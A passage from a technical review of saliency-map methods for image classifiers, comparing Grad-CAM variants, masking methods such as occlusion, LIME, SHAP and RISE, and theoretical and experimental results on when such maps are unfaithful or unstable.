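Draelos and Carin prove that, for any network that ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer gives each feature-map cell's exact contribution to the logit. The gradient in such a network equals the layer's weights, and the network adds up the products of these weights and the feature values to get the logit. But each cell responds to a wide patch of the image, so the pixels under a cell that scores zero may still affect the logit through other cells.

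HiResCAM's guarantee makes little difference for the usual ImageNet networks. On ResNet and GoogLeNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same final-layer map once negative scores are removed. The maps can differ on VGG-16, but the guarantee doesn't cover that network because it has three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. Saturation there can make the gradient zero even for a feature that matters. Draelos and Carin recommend using a network that ends in a single fully connected layer for applications that need a guarantee.

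Grad-CAM's error does occur in trained networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) made a VGG network unable to use part of the image and found that Grad-CAM still highlighted that part.

People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of maps, made with a modified ResNet-34 from photographs of everyday scenes in PASCAL VOC, a dataset separate from ImageNet. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger and more focused on the object, so Grad-CAM's averaging made its maps more plausible even though it made them less faithful to the model.

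### Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses photographs that contain several objects of the same class. In its example, three 80-cell feature maps each respond to a different object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells respectively. The gradient is 1 wherever a map responds and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, which gives 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest object gets less than a seventh of the weight of the largest and almost vanishes from the saliency map.

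Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. In this example it divides by the number of responding cells, so all three feature maps get a weight of 1. The general formula involves second and third derivatives, but in a ReLU network these reduce to powers of the ordinary gradient, so the method still needs only one backward pass. Because the method drops negative gradients, it leaves out evidence against the class.

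Score-CAM avoids gradients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, found a photograph in which the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, one that responded to an animal's head, raised the class score least when they showed the network only the area it highlighted. Their method measures this effect for every feature map:

1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the photograph and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
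2. Multiply the photograph by it, which dims the areas where the feature map is weak.
3. Run the network on the result and subtract the class score for a baseline image.
4. Turn the differences for all the feature maps into weights with a softmax, and add up the feature maps with those weights.

VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so one saliency map takes more than 512 runs of the network. The softmax also exaggerates differences. If three feature maps raise the score by 5, 3 and 0, their weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. Even a feature map that lowers the score gets a small positive weight.

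Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM still apply one weight to each whole feature map. In the four-cell example, Grad-CAM++ would therefore highlight the top left too. Score-CAM computes its weights from actual changes in the network's output, but its final map can't show that a feature matters in one place and not in another.

### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus, who developed deconvolution, also tried occlusion, the most direct form of masking. The software covers one patch of the image, runs the network and records how far the class score falls. It then moves the patch and repeats the measurement until it has covered the whole image. A 32 by 32 pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 = 169 positions in a 224 by 224 image, and each needs one run of the network. Where patches overlap, the software can average the drops for all the patches that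 cover a pixel.

Patch size limits what the map can show. A large patch can't separate a beagle's ear from its eye, while a small one may hide too little to affect the score. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that occlusion and Grad-CAM highlighted very similar areas, and that Grad-CAM took a small fraction of the computation.

Covering one patch at a time also misses evidence when other evidence can replace it. For example, a network might recognise a beagle by either its ears or its muzzle, with a "beagle" score of 10 when at least one is visible and 0 when neither is. Covering only the ears or only the muzzle leaves the score at 10, so occlusion assigns both an importance of 0.

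### LIME and Shapley values

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) hides several regions at once. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it as approximating a complicated model near one input with a simple one, such as a linear function with few non-zero weights, and using those weights as the explanation. For photographs, the inputs to the simple model are usually superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. The software hides random combinations of superpixels, runs the network on each combination and fits a linear function that predicts the class score from which superpixels are visible. The weight of each superpixel is its score in the saliency map. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME and used it in a well-known study of a husky and wolf classifier.

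For the beagle, there are four combinations of ears and muzzle. If LIME counts them equally, the best linear fit is

predicted score = 2.5 + 5 × (ears visible) + 5 × (muzzle visible)

Both regions now get a score of 5. The fit predicts 2.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 12.5, while the network returns 0, 10, 10 and 10. Each prediction is off by 2.5 because a linear function can't represent a case where either region alone is enough for the full score. LIME's scores describe the fitted function, so they reflect the network's behavior accurately only when the fit is close.

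Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are regions and the payoff is the class score. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, give the formula for region i out of M regions:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every combination of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in it, and v(S) is the class score when only those regions are visible. The difference in the second bracket is the effect of revealing region i. The first bracket weights it so that every order of revealing the regions counts equally. With the beagle, revealing the ears first raises the score by 10, and revealing them after the muzzle doesn't change it. Each order has a weight of 1/2, so the ears and the muzzle each get 5. These scores add up to 10, the full difference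 between showing both regions and showing neither.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the class score for every combination of superpixels, and 50 superpixels have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, runs the network on a sample of combinations and fits a linear function as LIME does, but weights the combinations so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

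LIME and KernelSHAP scores depend on how the software divides the image into superpixels, which may cut an ear in two or join it to the grass behind it. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore replace superpixels with connected bright or dark shapes, which they extract from the photograph at several scales. They turn absent shapes mid-grey and leave pixels that belong to no shape unchanged. Small shapes can lie inside larger ones, and a pixel stays visible as long as any shape that contains it is present, so hiding the shape of an eye changes nothing while the shape of the head is present. They acknowledge that their method may work less well for networks that rely on fine texture.

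### Random masks and optimized masks

RISE doesn't divide the image into objects or superpixels. It samples many small random masks, enlarges each to the size of the photograph and runs the network on the masked image. The score for a pixel is the average class score over the masks that leave it visible. (The same work introduced deletion and insertion curves, which researchers use to compare saliency maps.)

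In the beagle example, with each region visible half the time, the average score is 10 when the ears are visible and 10 when the muzzle is. A patch of lawn that has no effect still averages 7.5, because three of the four combinations of visible and hidden ears and muzzle give a score of 10. Only the differences between pixels are therefore informative. A small sample of masks also makes the map noisy, because a patch of lawn may happen to be visible more often when the ears are.

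Other methods search for one good mask. An early version adjusted a mask gradually to find a small area with a large effect on the output, so the result depended on how heavily the search penalised the mask's size. Extremal perturbation, which Fong and colleagues introduced in 2019, fixes the area in advance and looks for the smooth mask of that area that gives the highest class score. Each step of the search needs a forward and a backward pass, and the search starts again for each photograph. If the allowed area is just large enough for the beagle's ears or its muzzle, either is a correct answer, and the mask would highlight one and leave the other blank even though the network can use both.

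Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, propose a recent method of this kind, SEAMS. It looks for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output, such as its probability for one class. Every pixel has a positive number u, and the mask is

M = clip(α × u / mean(u), 0, 1)

where "clip" cuts off values above 1. The budget α starts at 0.25, which lets about a quarter of the image through. Raising u for one pixel lowers the share of all the others, so pixels compete for the budget and most end up close to 0 or 1.

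The network receives the original pixel where the mask is 1 and, where it is 0, a mixture of a heavily distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same photograph. With α = 0.25, the mixture is one quarter distorted and three quarters blurred. Over 2,000 steps, the search reduces the squared difference between the network's output for this composite and its original output, plus a penalty of 2α for a large budget. At each step it also shifts, rotates or recolours the composite slightly at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

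Trędowicz and colleagues tested SEAMS on ImageNet-1k with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and with several transformers. Different networks often needed different regions to preserve their outputs about equally well. Trędowicz and colleagues claim only that the selected pixels are sufficient within the composite. The blurred copy outside the mask still shows the large areas of colour, so a network that relies partly on green grass could still use that colour.

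### What replaces the hidden pixels

A network learns from ordinary photographs, which rarely contain flat grey squares with sharp edges or scenes that are mostly missing. Its filters still respond to those edges and flat areas, but training did not make its outputs on such images meaningful. The class score may therefore fall because masking removed evidence or because the network is reacting to the replacement pixels. For example, a black square over the lawn might resemble a television screen, raising the logit for "screen" and lowering the probability of "beagle" even if the grass had no influence.

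Every way of replacing hidden pixels has a similar problem. Score-CAM multiplies the photograph by a mask, which moves hidden pixels towards black or the average training colour. Blurring avoids sharp edges but leaves colour and layout. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) say in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* that plain occlusion shifts images significantly away from the data the network was trained on. They fill the hidden areas with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the photograph.

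Noise is unusual too, so Formby and colleagues train the classifier on both masked and complete images, together with a second network that produces the masks. Masked images are then no longer unusual inputs for the classifier. However, this method explains only a classifier trained in that way, so it can't show what a downloaded VGG-16 relies on.

### The methods compared

Prabhakaran and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet photographs, averaging over ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a transformer. Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds per image, Score-CAM 0.79, KernelSHAP with 50 superpixels 0.82 and Integrated Gradients 1.64. Their own method, MorphoSHAP, took 0.13 seconds. Integrated Gradients needs many backward passes, so methods that use gradients are not always faster than masking.

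The table covers these methods and those that send signals back to the pixels. A "run" is one forward pass through the network, and a "gradient" is a forward and a backward pass.

| Method | Access to the network | Resolution | Cost of one map | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradients | Pixel | 1 gradient | Which pixels would affect the score most if they changed slightly? |
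| Gradient times input | Gradients | Pixel | 1 gradient | What would each pixel contribute if the network were linear with these slopes? |
| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | All layers | Pixel | 1 run and 1 modified backward pass | Which patterns remain after blocking negative signals? |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | All layers | Pixel | 1 run and 1 modified backward pass | How does a chosen rule divide the output among the pixels? |
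| DeepLIFT | All layers | Pixel | 2 runs and 1 modified backward pass | How does a chosen rule divide the difference from the baseline output? |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | Pixel | 20 to 300 gradients | How much does each pixel add on a straight path from the baseline image? |
| Reveal-IG | Gradients | Pixel | 500 gradients | How much does each pixel add as noise gives way to the photograph? |
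| SmoothGrad | Gradients | Pixel | About 50 gradients | Which pixels affect the score most, on average, in noisy copies? |
| Class activation mapping | Last feature maps and weights | 7×7 or 14×14 | 1 run, sometimes after retraining | How much does each cell contribute to the logit? |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | 7×7 or 14×14 | 1 run and a partial backward pass | Where are the features that raise the logit on average? |
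| Grad-CAM++ | Feature maps and their gradients | 7×7 or 14×14 | 1 run and a partial backward pass | Where are those features if small objects count as much as large ones? |
| HiResCAM | Feature maps and their gradients | 7×7 or 14×14 | 1 run and a partial backward pass | How much does each cell contribute, if the final layer is linear? |
| Score-CAM | Feature maps and scores | 7×7 or 14×14 | 1 run per feature map | Where are the features whose areas give a high score by themselves? |
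| Occlusion | Scores | Patch | 1 run per position | How far does the score fall without this patch? |
| LIME | Scores | Superpixel | 1 run per sampled combination | Which regions count most in a simple model fitted near this image? |
| KernelSHAP, MorphoSHAP | Scores | Superpixel or shape | 1 run per sampled combination | How much does revealing this region add, averaged over all orders? |
| RISE | Scores | Enlarged random mask | 1 run per mask | How high is the score, on average, when this pixel is visible? |
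| Extremal perturbation | Gradients | Smooth mask | 1 gradient per search step | Which area of a given size produces the highest score? |
| SEAMS | Gradients | Pixel | 2,000 search steps | Which few pixels are enough to preserve the output? |
| Spatial attention noise masking | Control of training | Pixel | 1 run of the mask network, after joint training | Which pixels are enough for a classifier trained with masks? |

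## What mathematical analysis proves about the maps

A mathematical proof can cover every network of a certain kind, while an experiment covers only the networks and photographs tested. But a proof's conclusion holds only under its assumptions, which ImageNet networks don't always meet. The proofs about saliency maps concern whether a map depends on details that don't affect the network's output, whether it depends on the class at all, and what a reader can safely infer from it.

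### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, start from a change that should make no difference. One program stores black as 0 and white as 1. Another stores black as −1 and white as 0, so every input is lower by 1. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. If its input changes from x to x + m, replacing the constant b with b − w·m cancels the change:

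w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

The rest of the network receives the same responses, so it gives the same output. The gradient also stays the same, because the weights haven't changed. Gradient times input changes, because it multiplies the gradient by x in one network and by x + m in the other.

Suppose two networks each compute an output from a single pixel, x. The first codes black as 0 and white as 1, and its output is 2x. The second codes black as −1 and white as 0, and its output is 2x + 2. Both output 2 for a white pixel, but gradient times input attributes 2 × 1 = 2 to that pixel in the first network and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. Integrated Gradients attributes 2 to it in both networks if the baseline is black. If the baseline is the number zero, the attributions are 2 and 0, because zero stands for black in the first network and white in the second.

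Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this with a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical for both versions, but those from gradient times input, basic relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differed. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged. In another test, they shifted the digits by adding a faint drawing of a cat, and the cat appeared in the maps, even for Integrated Gradients with a black baseline.

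The cat result doesn't carry over directly to ImageNet networks. In a fully connected layer every unit has its own constant, so the layer can cancel a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. A convolutional filter uses the same constant everywhere, so the first layer of VGG-16 can cancel a uniform change of colour but not, in general, a drawing. Even a uniform change doesn't cancel exactly near the edges unless the zeros that pad the image shift too. Uniform changes matter in practice because some programs subtract the average colour from each photograph and others don't.

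Kindermans and colleagues propose a further axiom, input invariance, under which a change that does not affect the network's behaviour should not affect the map either. They note that normalising the data would protect many methods from the shifts they tested, but not from every possible transformation. Shifting the baseline along with the photograph protects Integrated Gradients from any constant shift, because the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′ and the gradients along the path are the same.

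### Adding the same amount to every logit

A second argument concerns the output. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit. The softmax cancels it:

exp(z(c) + g) / Σₖ exp(z(k) + g) = exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

Adding the same function g of the input image to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of every logit. Since g can be any differentiable function, someone could choose it to make the gradient map look like almost anything.

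For example, let x₁ measure a dark patch on a dog's back and x₂ the brightness of an empty corner. The logit for "beagle" is 3x₁ and the logit for "English foxhound" is x₁, so the gradient for "beagle" is (3, 0). Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits changes it to (3, 5). The corner now has the higher score, although it has no effect on either probability. The difference between the two logits is still 2x₁, with a gradient of (2, 0), because g cancels. A map of what favors "beagle" over "English foxhound", based on this difference, is therefore unaffected by adding g.

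The same holds for the logarithm of a class's probability. Its gradient is the gradient of the class logit minus the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. These weights add up to 1, so the gradient of g cancels out.

In ResNet-50, adding the same number to the weights that connect one feature map to all 1,000 classes raises every logit equally. No probability changes, but every class activation map gains a scaled copy of that feature map. Each map still accounts exactly for its class's logit, but different logits can give the same predictions. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a similar change on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, with a photograph of a football. Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner, while those computed from the probabilities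 didn't change.

Srinivas and Fleuret then asked why gradient maps of ordinary networks show recognisable structure when nothing in the predictions requires it. They hypothesise that the logit for a class also roughly measures how typical an image is of that class. The gradient would then show which changes make the image more typical, including changes to features that the class shares with many others. A map for "beagle" could highlight a dog's eyes even if they don't help to tell a beagle from a foxhound.

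Srinivas and Fleuret tested this hypothesis on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that is separate from ImageNet. They trained some networks so that the implicit measure fitted real images better, and one so that it fitted worse. Then they replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. Maps from the better-fitting networks preserved the most accuracy. These maps also identified dispensable pixels in an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This result supports the hypothesis. It also counts against treating such a score as proof that a map is faithful to a network, since the best-scoring maps came from a different one. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers.

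Maps computed from probabilities instead of logits have problems too. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a fine ripple to the training loss can change the loss by less than 0.001 but its gradient by 1. The gradient of the loss is also close to zero when the network is almost certain of the right answer, so small irregularities can dominate the map. In the tests in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), class activation methods tended to do better on probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better on logits.

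### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

The sharp maps of guided backpropagation led researchers to suspect that they depend little on the class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a reason in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one fully connected layer, with all weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Such a network has learned nothing, so a faithful map should look like noise. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation instead returns approximately the input image, whatever the class.

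The argument has four steps:

1. The signal that reaches each hidden unit from a logit is that unit's weight in the final layer. Half of these weights are positive and half negative.
2. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the rest can no longer cancel.
3. It passes the remaining signals only through filters that responded to the patch of image under them. These filters all resemble the patch to some degree, and their other features vary at random and average out.
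4. Their sum therefore looks like the patch, and the overlapping patches together rebuild the image.

A two-pixel patch, (1, 0), is enough to illustrate this. The example network has four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each included twice, once with a final weight of 1 and once with −1. The two copies of each filter cancel, so the logit is 0 for every patch. Only the first two filters respond to (1, 0).

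| Method | Filters that contribute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The two that respond, each with weights 1 and −1 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | All four, with weight 1 | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | The two that respond, with weight 1 | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns a copy of the patch, twice as bright, for a network whose output never depends on the image. Deconvolution doesn't recover the patch here because it ignores which filters responded. With max pooling, the recorded switches tend to point to units that responded, and Nie and colleagues show that deconvolution then recovers much of the image too.

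The effect requires small filters. For filters with 27 weights, like those in VGG-16's first layer, Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed to bring the error below 0.1. A unit connected to the whole photograph has 150,528 weights, and averaging over a realistic number of such units leaves noise. In their experiments, 70,000 fully connected units couldn't match the picture that 64 small filters produced.

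The theorem doesn't apply to a trained VGG-16, whose weights are far from independent. Nie and colleagues argue more loosely that trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the recovery is only partial. They also observe that the weights leading into different units of the first fully connected layer have very similar distributions, and infer that the signals from these units produce nearly the same picture. This inference is weak, because two sets of weights can have the same distribution but a different arrangement. Their measurements are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two classes at random and compared the two maps. In the trained VGG-16, the maps differed much more for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution.

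The partial copy omits patches that the convolutional layers filter out, so it gives some information about which details reach the later layers, but not about which of those details favour one class over another.

### How class information disappears with depth

Some versions of relevance propagation lose information about the class for another reason. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule passes back only positive contributions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) write each layer's step as multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries, so the backward pass multiplies the starting relevance by a long chain of such matrices.

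Each multiplication mixes the entries of the vector and brings different starting vectors closer together. Suppose each unit in a two-unit layer passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit below. One class starts with all its relevance in the first unit, (1, 0), and another with all of it in the second, (0, 1).

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
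|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

After five layers the two maps are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. Rescaling a map for display removes the scaling factor, so in the limit the displayed map does not depend on the class. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal.

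A real network has a finite number of layers, and convolutions mix neighbouring positions more slowly than fully connected layers mix units, so the theorem doesn't determine how close a given network comes to the limit. Sixt and colleagues measured this on 200 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They sent two random vectors backward through the networks and measured the cosine similarity between them along the way, which is 1 when their directions are identical. Under most of the modified propagation rules, the similarity reached at least 0.99, and the maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, for example, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" looked almost the same.

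Negative relevance can prevent this convergence, but the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 includes some and still converged. Basic relevance propagation did not converge, and neither did DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction from DeepLIFT, it converged. The problem doesn't affect methods that use the true gradient, such as SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, or masking methods such as occlusion and LIME.

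Engineers who use relevance propagation rarely apply one rule throughout a network. They commonly use the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule only in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues tested this combination too. In VGG-16, changing the later layers did change the maps, but mainly by making whole areas brighter or darker while the fine detail stayed the same. The combination helped little in ResNet-50, because the averaging step before the single fully connected layer sends the same signal to every position. Another proposal subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one. This makes the differences between classes visible, but they are small because the two maps are nearly equal.

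The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights and applies a ReLU to the signal. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a single explanation for both families, based on how closely the maps align with the input, and claims to need milder assumptions.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are among the methods that avoid these failures, and many researchers prefer them for the axioms they satisfy. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these axioms limit what anyone can infer from the scores. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a modest form of linearity, which requires that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would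 get from its own function alone.

They consider how the output responds when one input changes within a chosen distance of its current value. For example, would brightening a region raise the logit for "beagle", lower it or leave it unchanged? Two further assumptions are needed. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes being considered, as a black image usually does. The family of possible networks must also be rich enough to contain many piecewise linear functions, which is true of ReLU networks of reasonable size.

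For a function with one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at the photograph minus the output at the baseline, so the score depends only on the function's values at those two points. The table shows four such functions, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising x slightly above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
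| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 2x − 3 × ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change |

A score of 1 is compatible with all three responses, and two functions that are both flat near x = 2 can get different scores. In a rich family of networks, it is always possible to change the function between the baseline and the photograph so that it produces any chosen score, without changing its behaviour near the photograph. By linearity, the same construction works for one input among many.

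Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a test between two hypotheses, for example "the output rises" and "the output falls". A rule uses the scores to pick one, and its worst-case accuracy is measured separately for networks where each hypothesis is true. Two networks with opposite behaviour can have the same scores, so the rule picks "rises" equally often for both. If it does so 80% of the time, it is right 80% of the time for one network and 20% for the other. The two worst-case accuracies therefore can't add up to more than 100%, a total that random guessing also reaches.

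For an ImageNet network, a positive Integrated Gradients score on a beagle's ears doesn't guarantee that making them more prominent would raise the logit, and a score of zero on the snow behind a husky doesn't guarantee that the network is insensitive to snow. The plain gradient does show how the logit responds to very small changes in the image. Complete and linear methods, such as Integrated Gradients, can fail even for these small changes, because their scores also depend on how the network behaves far from the image, near the baseline.

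Integrated Gradients has both of the properties in the theorem, and they make its scores ambiguous about local behaviour. Sarpong and Commey therefore misstate the theorem when they summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable axioms at once.

Integrated Gradients was designed to divide the change in output from the baseline among the pixels, and the theorem does not invalidate that division. It does undermine a common way of reading the map, because people looking for a shortcut usually want to know what would happen if the cue were different.

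Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from that question and running the network on many changed inputs. To find out whether a classifier uses snow, an engineer would vary the snow over the range that matters and record the outputs. They argue that this simple approach can outperform many complicated methods once someone has defined the task. Testing one region with one kind of change is easy, but testing every combination of regions is much harder. With photographs, the approach also shares a difficulty with masking methods, because the engineer has to replace the snow with something.

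### Curvature and stability

The results so far compare maps of different networks or classes, but a map can also change sharply between two photographs that look the same. Srinivas and Fleuret list several papers on this, including *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019) by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), by Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, measures how large the effect can be and connects it to the shape of the function the network computes.

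They used a pre-trained VGG-16, ImageNet photographs and six methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation. For each method, they altered 100 photographs so slightly that the changes were hard to see. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001, but each map came to resemble that of an unrelated photograph. For example, a picture of a dog got the map of a cat. The results were similar for ResNet-18 and two other convolutional networks.

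All the images that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. A short step along the surface leaves the output unchanged. The step barely turns the gradient if the surface is nearly flat, but can turn it a long way if the surface bends sharply. For example, moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, and by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1.

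In a ReLU network the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. To get a finite bound, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

A large β gives almost the same function as ReLU, and a small β rounds the corner more. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The slope of softplus goes from about 0.27 to 0.73 with β = 10, and from about 0.48 to 0.52 with β = 1. Provided that the gradient doesn't vanish nearby, they prove that

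change in the gradient's direction ≤ β × C × d

where d is the distance between the two images along the surface and C depends on the network's weights. Two images can be close in a straight line and still far apart along a bent surface, so a small visible difference doesn't guarantee a small d.

The bound suggests lowering β as a remedy. The classifier still uses ReLUs to make predictions, and softplus replaces them only when computing the map. With β around 1, the maps of the altered photographs were again close to the original maps for all the methods tested. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a single-layer network, the two are equivalent if SmoothGrad averages over enough noisy copies with a suitable distribution of noise. For deeper networks, the similarity has been observed but not proved. Softplus takes much less computation, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass.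 Both methods made the maps considerably harder, though not impossible, to manipulate.

Like SmoothGrad, softplus makes maps more stable but somewhat less faithful to the original network, because they describe a smoothed version of it. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how much the maps can change. It guarantees that strong smoothing keeps maps stable, but only the experiments show that maps are unstable without smoothing.

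### How often trained networks meet the worst case

Most of these theorems show that a misleading case exists, or describe what happens in a network with random weights. Trained networks are a tiny part of all possible networks, and the proofs don't show how many of them are affected. Training probably reduces the problem of the logit shift. The gradients of the usual training loss with respect to the 1,000 logits always add up to zero, so the loss never changes the average of the classes' final-layer weights. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks the average left over from the random starting values. A network trained this way should therefore have little of the common component that Srinivas and Fleuret add by hand, and a map of a class's logit should come close to comparing that class with the average of all the others.

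Sixt and colleagues found the loss of class information in standard trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues report that complete and linear methods also failed on average in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images, so the failures aren't confined to contrived functions. But their theorem can't be used to calculate how often a positive Integrated Gradients score in VGG-16 belongs to a region that would lower the logit if it became more prominent. That frequency depends on the network, the photographs and the size of the change, and has to be measured.

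The worst case matters more when a network's supplier has a reason to mislead, because an auditor can't assume that the network is typical. Sixt and colleagues cite one group that changed Grad-CAM's maps at will by modifying a network slightly, and another that built a biased classifier whose bias didn't show up in LIME or Shapley-based scores.

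## Experiments that randomize the network or its labels

A randomization test removes what a network has learned, either by randomizing its weights or by retraining it on shuffled labels, then computes the saliency map again and compares it with the original. If the map for a photograph of a bird stays the same, it can't be showing what the network learned about birds. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced both tests.

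### Randomizing the weights

For ImageNet, Adebayo and colleagues used a pre-trained Inception v3, which they divided into 17 blocks. They randomized the weights of the block nearest the output, then each earlier block in turn, until the whole network was random. At each stage, they recomputed the maps for the same photographs. In a separate series, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers each map depended on. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

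They compared the maps in three ways:

- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, the variation and the pattern of scores in small windows of the two maps.
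- Histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) record the directions of the edges in each 16 by 16 pixel cell of a map. Here "gradient" means a change in brightness across the map, not the gradient of the class score.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 ImageNet validation images with random noise to get a baseline for their similarity measures. Every measure was within 0.005 of zero, so a value well above that indicates a real resemblance.

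The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation partly copies the photograph, so it would be expected to fail this test, as would Guided Grad-CAM, which uses it.

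However, whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed near the top of the range, as did those of the two methods that failed.

In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had become random, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. For example, if the scores of four pixels change from (4, −3, 2, −1) to (−4, 3, −2, 1), the rank correlation is 1 for absolute values and −1 for signed scores. If the signs change at random over thousands of pixels, the signed correlation is close to 0, but a picture that shows only absolute values looks the same.

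Both methods involve multiplying by the pixel values, which explains why the outline survives. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated both products. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this multiplication carries the image's patterns into the map regardless of the network's weights.

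### Retraining on shuffled labels

The other test keeps the training images but shuffles their labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on such data until they predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. The networks could only do this by memorising the images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' saliency maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

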